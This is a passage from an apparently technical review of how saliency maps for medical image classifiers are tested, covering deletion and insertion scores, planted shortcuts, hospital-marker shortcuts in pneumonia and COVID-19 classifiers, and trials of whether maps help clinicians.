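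Some shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. For example, the direction of the X-ray beam, back to front or front to back, affects the whole radiograph. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes training a second network to predict this direction from the classifier's pneumonia score alone. The network predicted direction much better than it predicted the patient's sex, for which it did no better than chance. The classifier may therefore depend on beam direction. However, sicker patients are more often X-rayed from the front, in bed, so even the scores of a classifier that used only the lungs would be somewhat correlated with direction.

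### Deletion and insertion

Researchers usually test the map itself by altering parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the two scores that most later studies use. They wanted a test that did not depend on where people think the evidence is, since a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it.

For deletion, software blanks the pixels from the highest-scored to the lowest and records the predicted probability as it goes. For insertion, it starts from an empty or blurred canvas and restores the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the resulting curve:

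$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p\big(x^{-q}\big)\,dq, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 p\big(x^{+q}\big)\,dq$$

Here $x^{-q}$ is the image with the fraction $q$ of pixels that the map ranks highest removed, and $x^{+q}$ is the canvas with only those pixels restored. If the map is faithful to the model, the probability should drop sharply early in deletion and recover early in insertion, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

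Suppose a classifier relies on one quarter of a radiograph, giving a probability of 0.9 with that quarter and 0.1 without it. Software then removes the quarters one at a time, starting with the one the saliency map ranks highest. If the map ranks the important quarter first, the classifier's probabilities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the deletion score is 0.20, compared with 0.80 if the map ranks that quarter last. These scores are the same whether the quarter contains a collapsed lung or a tube.

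A map with poor localization but a good deletion score is probably an accurate map of a classifier that relies on something other than the outlined area. The attention maps in the study by Wollek and colleagues are close to an example. On the radiographs where little of their highlighted area matched the outlines, their deletion score was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM. When Wollek and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked patches first, which should preserve the prediction for longer, the areas under the curve were 0.67 for the attention maps and 0.37 for Grad-CAM.

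A study of heart scans suggests that a classifier can rely on the right anatomy while its saliency maps fail to show it. Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026), in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, trained networks to recognise tetralogy of Fallot, a congenital heart defect, in 84 children. Doctors mostly scan for this condition in infancy, so the study matched patients and controls by age and sex to stop the networks from learning to recognise babies. Hiding the places that physicians had marked affected the prediction 1.8 to 4.1 times as much as hiding other tissue at a similar distance, yet Grad-CAM maps did not consistently beat random maps of the same resolution. The occlusion test used a network that took in the whole heart, so its result may not apply to the versions given only part of it.

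### Why blanked images mislead

Deletion has the same weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues saw in occlusion. The probability may fall because the evidence has been removed or because the altered image is unlike a real radiograph. Training adjusts the weights to give good answers on real radiographs, but it does not control the answers for radiographs with holes in them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that the two causes of the fall cannot be separated without retraining the network.

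Blanking can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain canvas, a network may classify the image as a balloon. A black patch with a sharp edge over a lung could similarly resemble a pocket of air. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion to reduce this problem, but not for deletion, because a good network can often infer what a small blurred area contained. Wollek and colleagues replaced deleted patches with patches from an image to which their network gave a probability of zero. This guarantees that the curve ends at zero, but the joins between two patients' images are also unnatural.

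The 2018 benchmark's solution, called remove and retrain, deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the collection, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on images with holes, the holes are no longer unfamiliar to it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the holes become a new clue. If a method always highlighted the heart for one disease and the lung bases for another, the new network could predict the diagnosis from the positions of the missing pixels.

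Retraining also produces a network that may rely on different features from the original. Suppose a pneumothorax classifier relies on chest tubes, and an accurate map leads the researcher to delete them. The new network may learn to use the edge of the lung and do nearly as well, so accuracy hardly falls and the map looks wrong. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes a variant that blacks out random pixels during training, so that one network can handle gaps of every kind. This stops the network from using the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, but a hospital would still be testing a different network from the one it uses.

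Deletion and insertion can disagree simply because they start from different images. Deletion starts with the real image, so its early steps test the network on nearly normal images, whereas insertion starts with an empty one. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion favours spread-out maps, because they restore secondary evidence sooner, and deletion favours sharper ones.

### Planting a known answer

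Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by adding the shortcut themselves. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts on Stanford radiographs after adding a false signal to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the positive images and none of the negative ones. The signal was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area across the bottom.

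They then tested the maps only on images where adding the signal reversed the classifier's answer, so they knew the classifier was relying on it. Their main score was the share of the signal's pixels that fell within the top 10 per cent of the map. A random map would score about 0.1. They also compared each image's maps with and without the signal, because the maps should differ if the prediction does.

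Of the five methods tested on an ordinary network, SHAP did best. It was very good at finding the tag but had trouble with the lines, probably because it scores whole patches of the image and one patch can cover a small tag. The gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, did poorly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the signal about equally whether or not the classifier had learned to use it, so a developer who saw the tag highlighted could not tell whether the classifier relied on it. This fits the method's failure on the original randomization test.

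Attri-Net, a classifier that makes its prediction from its own maps, gave the most balanced results and was the only one to show the lines in a form people could easily read. Sun and colleagues take this as support for Rudin's case for interpretable models.

A test with a planted signal gives a definite answer only about that kind of signal. A tag has sharp edges and a fixed position, and the researcher knows where to look for it. A method that finds the tag may still miss a shortcut based on the texture of the whole image. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) casts doubt on whether the methods it tested would help a practitioner who does not know what the false signal is.

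### Four ways to remove a patch of breast

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the method of removing patches matters in deletion tests. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and ran the tests on 116 scans with seven saliency methods. They removed patches by painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the scan's darkest value, or using attention masking, which makes the transformer leave a patch out of its calculations.

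| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights with gradients across the network's layers. HiResCAM is similar to Grad-CAM but keeps the gradient of each cell separate. With attention masking, the best methods beat a random order by 0.176. With black patches, the lead was only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. A researcher who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps contained much information about the classifier.

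The black was ten standard deviations below the average brightness, darker than anything in the test scans. The scores in that column are all close to a third. A network that output the same probabilities for every blackened scan would average exactly a third over the three classes, because its three probabilities sum to 1. A few black patches may therefore have been enough to stop the network's output from depending on the scan.

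The order of the two leading methods changed with the type of patch, but the differences were small and their confidence intervals overlapped. In Poolpol and colleagues' malignant example, most methods highlighted the lesion. Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse of the class-specific maps, yet it tied for the best deletion score. When the researchers averaged each scan's Grad-CAM maps over the three possible diagnoses, the score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over plain attention maps may therefore come from targeting a specific diagnosis.

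The classifier was right in only 57 per cent of cases, although its AUROC for malignant lesions was 0.81. This does not invalidate the test, because a saliency map can still accurately show what a mediocre classifier relies on, but the methods might rank differently on a better classifier.

### Better-placed maps of brain tumours

If deletion scores depend so much on the protocol, a single score is weak evidence that a map is true to the model. Akter and colleagues used three measures on the brain tumour classifiers described earlier, which they trained with and without a reward for consistent Grad-CAM maps. The dataset has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each in turn, so no patient appeared in both the training and test data. The third measure in the table below, iterative removal of features, removes whole regions instead of single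 pixels.

| | Ordinary training | Rewarded for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Hit rate | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the map's total inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Iterative removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Localization improved on both scores, while faithfulness improved on insertion, worsened on another measure and stayed the same on the third. Someone who reported only insertion for faithfulness could have claimed that the new maps were better in every way.

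The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, but this may have little to do with the maps, because the two columns describe different classifiers. If the new classifier gave probabilities 0.05 higher on every partly blanked scan, both scores would rise by 0.05 even if its maps ranked the pixels no better. The standard deviations across the five groups were 0.06 or 0.07, so chance could also account for the changes.

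The results for pituitary tumours resemble those for the chest tube. The ordinary classifier recognised 94.9 per cent of the tumours, but the peak of its map was inside the tumour only 7.1 per cent of the time. The map's deletion score was 0.07, the best of the three tumour types, so blanking the highlighted areas destroyed the prediction almost at once. The maps may have been accurate and the classifier may have relied on something other than the tumour, since information outside the tumour can predict the type in this collection.

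For meningioma, another of the three types, the insertion score was 0.96 and the deletion score was 0.69. Such a high insertion score is possible only if the probability was high almost from the blank canvas onward, so the classifier seems to have tended to call nearly empty scans meningiomas. If so, the probability of a pituitary tumour would have fallen sharply whichever pixels were deleted first, and its deletion score of 0.07 is weak evidence of the map's quality. Deleting pixels in a random order, as Poolpol and colleagues did, would help to settle this.

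### Models that answer in words

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) applied three kinds of test to vision-language models that answer questions about chest radiographs. The first checked whether a model's attention fell more on radiologists' boxes than on boxes placed elsewhere, using 637 cases from the public PadChest collection. The second measured how much of each map lay inside radiologists' outlines in 643 cases from CheXlocalize. The third hid one small patch of the image at a time, usually out of 256, and checked whether the patches with the most attention were those that changed the answer most.

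Every vision-language model whose maps were tested failed at least one of these. The basic version of MedGemma put less attention on the correct box than on a shifted copy of it (0.037 against 0.042). No model had more than 22 per cent of its map inside the outlines. The occlusion test on PadChest is the most useful for separating the four cases, because it gives separate figures for the map and the model.

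| | Share of attention inside the box | Share of occlusion effect inside the box | Correlation between attention and occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.087 | 0.148 | −0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.198 | 0.031 | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.066 | 0.005 | +0.137 |

MedGemma relied on the radiologist's box more than its attention map suggested, so the map is partly at fault for the poor match. LLaVA-RAD, a model specialised for radiographs, hardly used the image and gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1 per cent of the time, so no saliency method could have produced a good map of how it reached its answers. Qwen3-VL is closest to the case missing from the table of four, since its attention fell on the correct box far more than its answers depended on that box. Its figures come from a coarser grid of 64 patches, so they are only roughly comparable with those of the other models.

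The correlations are all weak. A value of −0.098 means that attention to a patch was practically unrelated to the effect of hiding it, not that the map reliably highlighted the patches that mattered least. On another collection, VinDr-CXR, MedGemma's correlation was slightly positive, at 0.061. Integrated gradients, which have a firmer mathematical basis than attention, also failed to match the occlusion results on PadChest. Sadanandan and Behzadan filled the hidden patches with grey but report that no other filling made the correlation positive.

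Occlusion can also test a model without a saliency map. CheXagent, another model built for chest radiographs, does not give access to its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the effect of hiding the area a radiologist had boxed with the effect of hiding a random area of the same size. On VinDr-CXR, hiding the boxed area had a much larger effect. The difference grew when they used blur instead of grey, so it was probably not an artefact of the grey squares. On PadChest, there was no clear difference. The same model may therefore rely on the right part of the image at one hospital but not at another.

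For comparison, they made Grad-CAM maps of two ordinary classifiers trained on chest radiographs and report that both passed all three tests. This result supports the defenders of saliency maps. The classifiers' maps contained information about the finding and the prediction that shuffled or random maps did not. The failure of attention maps in vision-language models is therefore not evidence that Grad-CAM fails on a conventional classifier.

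The classifiers' passing scores are modest. The reported results cover the outlines and an insertion test, but not the comparison boxes or the patch-by-patch occlusion that revealed problems in the other models. On the outlines, the DenseNet's hit rate was 37.5 per cent, and 20.9 per cent of its map's total saliency fell inside them. A fine-tuned MedGemma scored slightly higher on both measures, at 42.9 and 21.4 per cent. On insertion, the DenseNet's maps scored 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. This difference of 0.024 is statistically convincing over 200 cases, but a doctor looking at one patient's map could not assume that the map showed what the classifier had used.

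## Whether the maps expose errors and shortcuts

Saliency maps that are too unreliable to trust for one patient may still help developers, who can look at hundreds of them, notice something odd and test it on the network. A doctor usually has only one map to help decide whether to believe a prediction. Maps have helped developers find real faults in networks, but other experiments were usually needed to confirm them. In the largest direct test on individual predictions, the maps gave almost no information about whether a prediction was correct beyond what the classifier's own confidence already provided.

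### Hospital markers and COVID-19

Saliency maps were only a small part of the evidence that a pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise hospitals, although researchers often cite the case as a fault that the maps exposed. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 radiographs from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A classifier trained on NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs had an AUROC of 0.931 on new radiographs pooled from both sources, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from the NIH alone and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

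The pooled figure was so high because 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai radiographs were labelled with pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH. At those rates, Mount Sinai supplied about 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set and only about 20 per cent of the other radiographs. A program that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, would have an AUROC of about (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2, or 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

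The saliency maps came from a different network, trained to identify the hospital where a radiograph was taken. It recognised 99.95 per cent of the NIH radiographs. In a sample of 100, an average of 35.7 of the map's 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. The corners contributed most, and on some images the map highlighted the metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. These maps show that a network can recognise the hospital from most parts of the image, but they do not show that the pneumonia classifier did so.

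The evidence about the pneumonia classifier came from an experiment that did not use saliency maps. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled radiographs and 0.732 on radiographs from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the pooled AUROC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUROC fell to 0.641. The classifier was evidently using the difference in rates between the hospitals.

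Another network could perfectly separate Mount Sinai's emergency radiographs from those taken on its wards. The two departments used equipment from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

Saliency maps contributed more to a study of COVID-19 classifiers. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied a common way of building such classifiers, taking all the COVID-19 radiographs from one source and all the others from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images, therefore predicted the label perfectly. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance when tested on radiographs from other hospitals.

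DeGrave and colleagues computed maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left and right markers, the image corners, the diaphragm and the shoulders. The team then edited radiographs to test whether two of these features outside the lungs influenced the predictions.

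They first swapped the markers between a radiograph with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative radiograph to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds far more than most random patches did. These figures come from individual images, so they do not show how often a marker decided the outcome.

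A third check used generative networks trained to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

Testing at other hospitals cannot replace this kind of investigation, because it does not reveal shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues suggest the patient's sex and position as examples. A saliency map might at least draw attention to the shoulders.

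Without a follow-up experiment, a suspicious map is only a reason to investigate. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes maps that highlighted heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations, "possibly" because the network used them as shortcuts. The word "possibly" is sensible because some saliency methods highlight sharp edges whether or not the network relies on them.

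### Better maps without better networks

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found little support for the idea that a network works better at new hospitals after training has moved its saliency maps onto the disease. They had set out to confirm this improvement, which one might expect if misplaced maps reveal shortcuts.

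In one experiment, researchers trained networks to recognise pneumonia using data in which the disease was linked to the direction of the X-ray beam. In training, 90 per cent of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed from one direction, and in testing most were X-rayed from the other. A network that relied on beam direction would therefore tend to rank patients without pneumonia above those with it. The network with ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.20, far worse than guessing.

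Viviano and colleagues then tried several ways to make the networks use the areas that radiologists had boxed. GradMask penalises large gradients outside the boxes. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the boxes in a copy of each radiograph and trains the network to represent the copy and the original alike.

| Test results with the link reversed | AUROC | IoU of gradient map | IoU of occlusion map |
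|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

ActDiff improved the predictions most, but its maps overlapped the boxes less than the ordinary network's did. GradMask produced the best gradient maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing, so a developer who chose between these networks by their maps would have picked the wrong one.

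This may be because the shortcut has no definite location. Beam direction also affects the area inside the boxes, so a network could use the right part of the lung and still rely on beam direction. On artificial images, where the shortcut was a small square in a corner, better maps did correlate with better predictions.

The maps were also of some use on real radiographs. When Viviano and colleagues linked enlarged hearts to the hospital instead, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.70, and the average map gave more weight to the shoulders than the map of networks trained without the link. They acknowledge that their samples were small and the links extreme. The overlaps in the pneumonia experiment were also all low, so it compared only poor maps. The experiment is still good evidence that developers cannot conclude a shortcut is fixed just because the map has moved onto the disease.

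### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

DeGrave and colleagues knew their data came from mismatched sources, so they had reason to look at markers and edges. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Julius Adebayo, first author of the randomization test paper, and three colleagues studied what happens when the user does not suspect a shortcut.

In one study, researchers trained networks on hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They planted a signal in the training images for one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it choose the linked class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

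The team used SSIM to compare the maps. The first two rows below compare each network's map of a tagged hand with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The third row compares the two networks' maps of a hand without a tag.

| SSIM | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
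| Faulty and normal networks, no tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The faulty network's maps resemble the ideal one, so they can help someone who already suspects the tag and has tagged images to check. But the maps of the normal network, which ignores the tag, have an SSIM only 0.09 to 0.21 lower. A developer could easily see a highlighted tag and wrongly conclude that the network uses it. The ideal map is mostly blank, which probably raises SSIM in both rows, so the difference between them is more informative than either value.

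The third row represents a developer who has only untagged images. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks, so the developer would notice little. The other three methods gave clearly different maps, but retraining alone could change maps by as much in the experiments by Arun and colleagues, so a difference of this size is not a sign of a fault. A developer with a faulty network also would not usually have a normal one to compare it with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the team knew it was there.

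The team also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. For the faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median with SmoothGrad was still 3 when the team had warned participants about possible shortcuts.

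Only one group clearly rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2. Its members had received the warning and saw scores for how much the classifier depended on named concepts. Because the judgements were about dogs, they are weak evidence of how well medical developers would do with radiographs.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, stating in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective". It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect shortcuts the user does not know about. However, a person would not always notice a measurable difference between maps, and the consistency score that Watson and colleagues used had the same weakness.

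### Comparing maps over a whole collection

Statistical analysis of many maps can also reveal patterns that nobody would see in a single one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, OSCAR, to locate shortcuts linked to a known patient attribute, such as sex. Networks can predict sex from a brain scan or chest radiograph even when clinicians cannot say which features reveal it.

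OSCAR uses three networks. The first is the classifier under examination. The second learns the same task from data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and the third learns to predict sex. For each network, the method computes a map of every test image, divides the map into regions and ranks the regions from most to least salient. The network's profile is the median rank of each region across all the images.

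If the classifier uses sex as a shortcut, its profile should resemble that of the sex network. But both may simply favour the middle of the chest, so OSCAR removes the resemblance that the balanced network can account for. With $T$ for the tested classifier, $S$ for the sex network and $B$ for the balanced one, the partial correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

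where $r_{TS}$ is the correlation between the profiles of $T$ and $S$, and so on. Suppose $T$ and $S$ each correlate at 0.6 with $B$. If they correlate at 0.36 with each other, the partial correlation is 0, because their resemblance to $B$ explains all of it. If they correlate at 0.8, it is 0.69.

Achara and colleagues trained classifiers for pleural effusion on 10,000 Stanford radiographs. In all but 50, the patient was either a woman with an effusion or a man without one. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for a ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for an InceptionV3, depending on how they divided the image. It fell towards zero as they added exceptions. For Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI, it was 0.89. On photographs of faces, the partial correlations were also similar from one training run to the next, although individual saliency maps often vary between runs.

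OSCAR distinguishes between using a patient's sex and merely encoding it. A simple classifier could predict sex from the internal features of the balanced ResNet50 almost as well as from those of the biased one (AUROCs of 0.909 and 0.924). Yet the balanced network did much better on its worst-served group of patients, so whether a network encoded sex was a poor guide to whether it relied on it.

The method's statistical tests probably overstate significance, because the permutation test shuffles image regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions share much of their information, since a ResNet50's Grad-CAM map of these radiographs has only 49 cells, but dividing the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 regions.

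Locating the shortcut did little to fix it on chest radiographs. Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspect regions when the network made its prediction. On the faces, this raised the ResNet50's accuracy for the worst-served group from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent. On the radiographs, it rose only from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent, and the InceptionV3's fell slightly. Achara and colleagues suggest that information about sex is spread over much of the chest, which would leave no small region to suppress.

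A hospital could use OSCAR to audit for shortcuts, including ones people cannot see, but someone first has to suspect a specific attribute. The hospital also needs labels for that attribute and images that are roughly aligned.

### Finding one wrong prediction

For an individual patient, a saliency map is useful if it warns of an error that the classifier's confidence does not already suggest. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps do this, using their DenseNet-121 and vision transformer on 25,554 radiographs from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. The networks checked each radiograph for up to 12 findings, making 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings they flagged as present were false alarms, so a good warning would have been valuable.

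They scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest, a measure they call anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80 per cent of the map's total, $E$ is 1.6. An evenly spread map scores 1.

For comparison, they built an error detector from two signs of confidence: how far the network's score lay from the threshold for flagging the finding, and whether the network gave similar probabilities for the radiograph and its mirror image. They fitted the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without $E$, and tested it on the other half and at the two outside sites. The AUROC below measures how well each score ranks correct flags above false ones.

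| AUROC for detecting false flags | $E$ alone | Confidence | Confidence and $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Vision transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Vision transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Vision transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

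The network's confidence only modestly predicts its errors, and adding the maps hardly improved the prediction. The largest gain was 0.0048 for findings the network flagged and 0.0076 for findings it did not flag, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 in either case.

Adding $E$ made the DenseNet's detector worse in Hanoi. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often than other flags with similar confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi flags with concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between the two sites, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM.

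Differences in the mix of findings probably explain much of the reversal. At the NIH, the median $E$ was 1.94 for flagged enlarged hearts and 1.44 for flagged infiltrates (hazy areas in the lung). Suppose that at one hospital most heart flags are right and most infiltrate flags are wrong. Flags with a high $E$ will then be right more often, even if $E$ can't separate right heart flags from wrong ones. At a hospital where infiltrate flags are more reliable than heart flags, flags with a high $E$ will be right less often. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the typical AUROC of $E$ for the DenseNet was close to chance at both hospitals, at 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

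A hospital that wanted to review fewer false alarms would do better to sort the model's flags by confidence than by how concentrated their saliency maps are. In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the DenseNet's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence margin lowered the rate to 42.1 per cent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3 per cent. At the NIH, keeping the half with the most concentrated maps raised the rate slightly, from 63.6 to 64.8 per cent.

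The maps were more useful for identifying missed findings, but only after local adjustment. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labelled cases from Stanford, adding $E$ raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. They think such cases would be better used to adjust the network's thresholds. The DenseNet detected 42.4 per cent of edema cases at the NIH but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford, even though its scores still ranked the Stanford cases fairly well.

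### What the score already contains

A map from a network like this DenseNet is not an independent measurement of the evidence. If $A_k(u)$ is the value of the last layer's feature map $k$ in cell $u$, $N$ the number of cells, $w_k$ the feature map's weight and $b$ the bias (a learned constant), the class score is

$$z = b + \sum_k w_k\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_u A_k(u)\right)$$

The class activation map, $M(u) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u)$, uses the same values and weights without the averaging. Adding up its cells gives

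$$\sum_u M(u) = \sum_k w_k \sum_u A_k(u) = N(z-b)$$

The map's total is therefore the number of cells times the class score minus its bias. Two maps with four cells each show what this means:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each map's cells add up to 4, so the score is 4/4, or 1, above the bias. The score would be the same wherever the 4 was on the map. A doctor therefore cannot use the map's total strength to detect a wrong score, because that total divided by 4 is just the score minus the bias. This equality is exact only for the full class activation map. Grad-CAM sets the −1 to zero and divides by 4, so its cells add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

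The location could still be informative despite the identity. If the 4 in the first map lies over a shoulder and the 4 in the second lies over the base of a lung, the difference does not affect the score, but a doctor might reasonably distrust the first map. In the data, $E$ was almost uncorrelated with the confidence margin for flagged findings, so it contained separate information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was right. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence in the chest, just as a correct flag does. The transformer's maps were no more useful, even though the identity does not apply to that model because it has no averaging step.

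$E$ is a crude summary of location because the chest region, which contained nearly all of the radiologists' annotations, also contained the heart and both lungs. A pneumothorax flag would get a high $E$ even if its map highlighted the middle of the heart, though a radiologist would probably notice that something was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues did not ask radiologists to use the maps, so their result does not show how often a person would catch such an error.

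## Whether the maps help clinicians

Doctors have information about the patient that the classifier lacks, and might notice errors that no calculation on a saliency map would detect. Researchers have compared how clinicians read images with and without maps. In the better-controlled studies, the classifier's prediction usually improved the diagnosis, and the map added little. Many clinicians followed wrong predictions even when they could see a map.

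A map with poor localization could still help by drawing a doctor's attention to part of an image they had skipped, and one with good localization could do harm if the doctor took it as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. To measure the map's effect, a study has to compare doctors who see the prediction and the map with doctors who see only the prediction. A comparison with doctors who see neither would measure the combined effect of the prediction and the map.

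### What a map adds to the prediction

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest trial with this comparison. The researchers recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician saw up to nine cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI, to measure unaided accuracy. In six others, everyone saw a model's predictions, and a randomly chosen 226 clinicians also saw saliency maps. For three of these six cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased.

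Clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time without help. The standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.5 to 5.2), and predictions with maps raised it by 4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9). The maps therefore account for about 1.5 points of the gain, which could easily be chance because the two intervals overlap widely.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with AI predictions, then with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. With the maps, they gave about seven more correct answers in 875 readings than with predictions alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and practice could have contributed to it because the maps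 always came last.

In another study in the review, 45 emergency physicians saw a model's predictions and Grad-CAM maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have ignored the system or already agreed with it.

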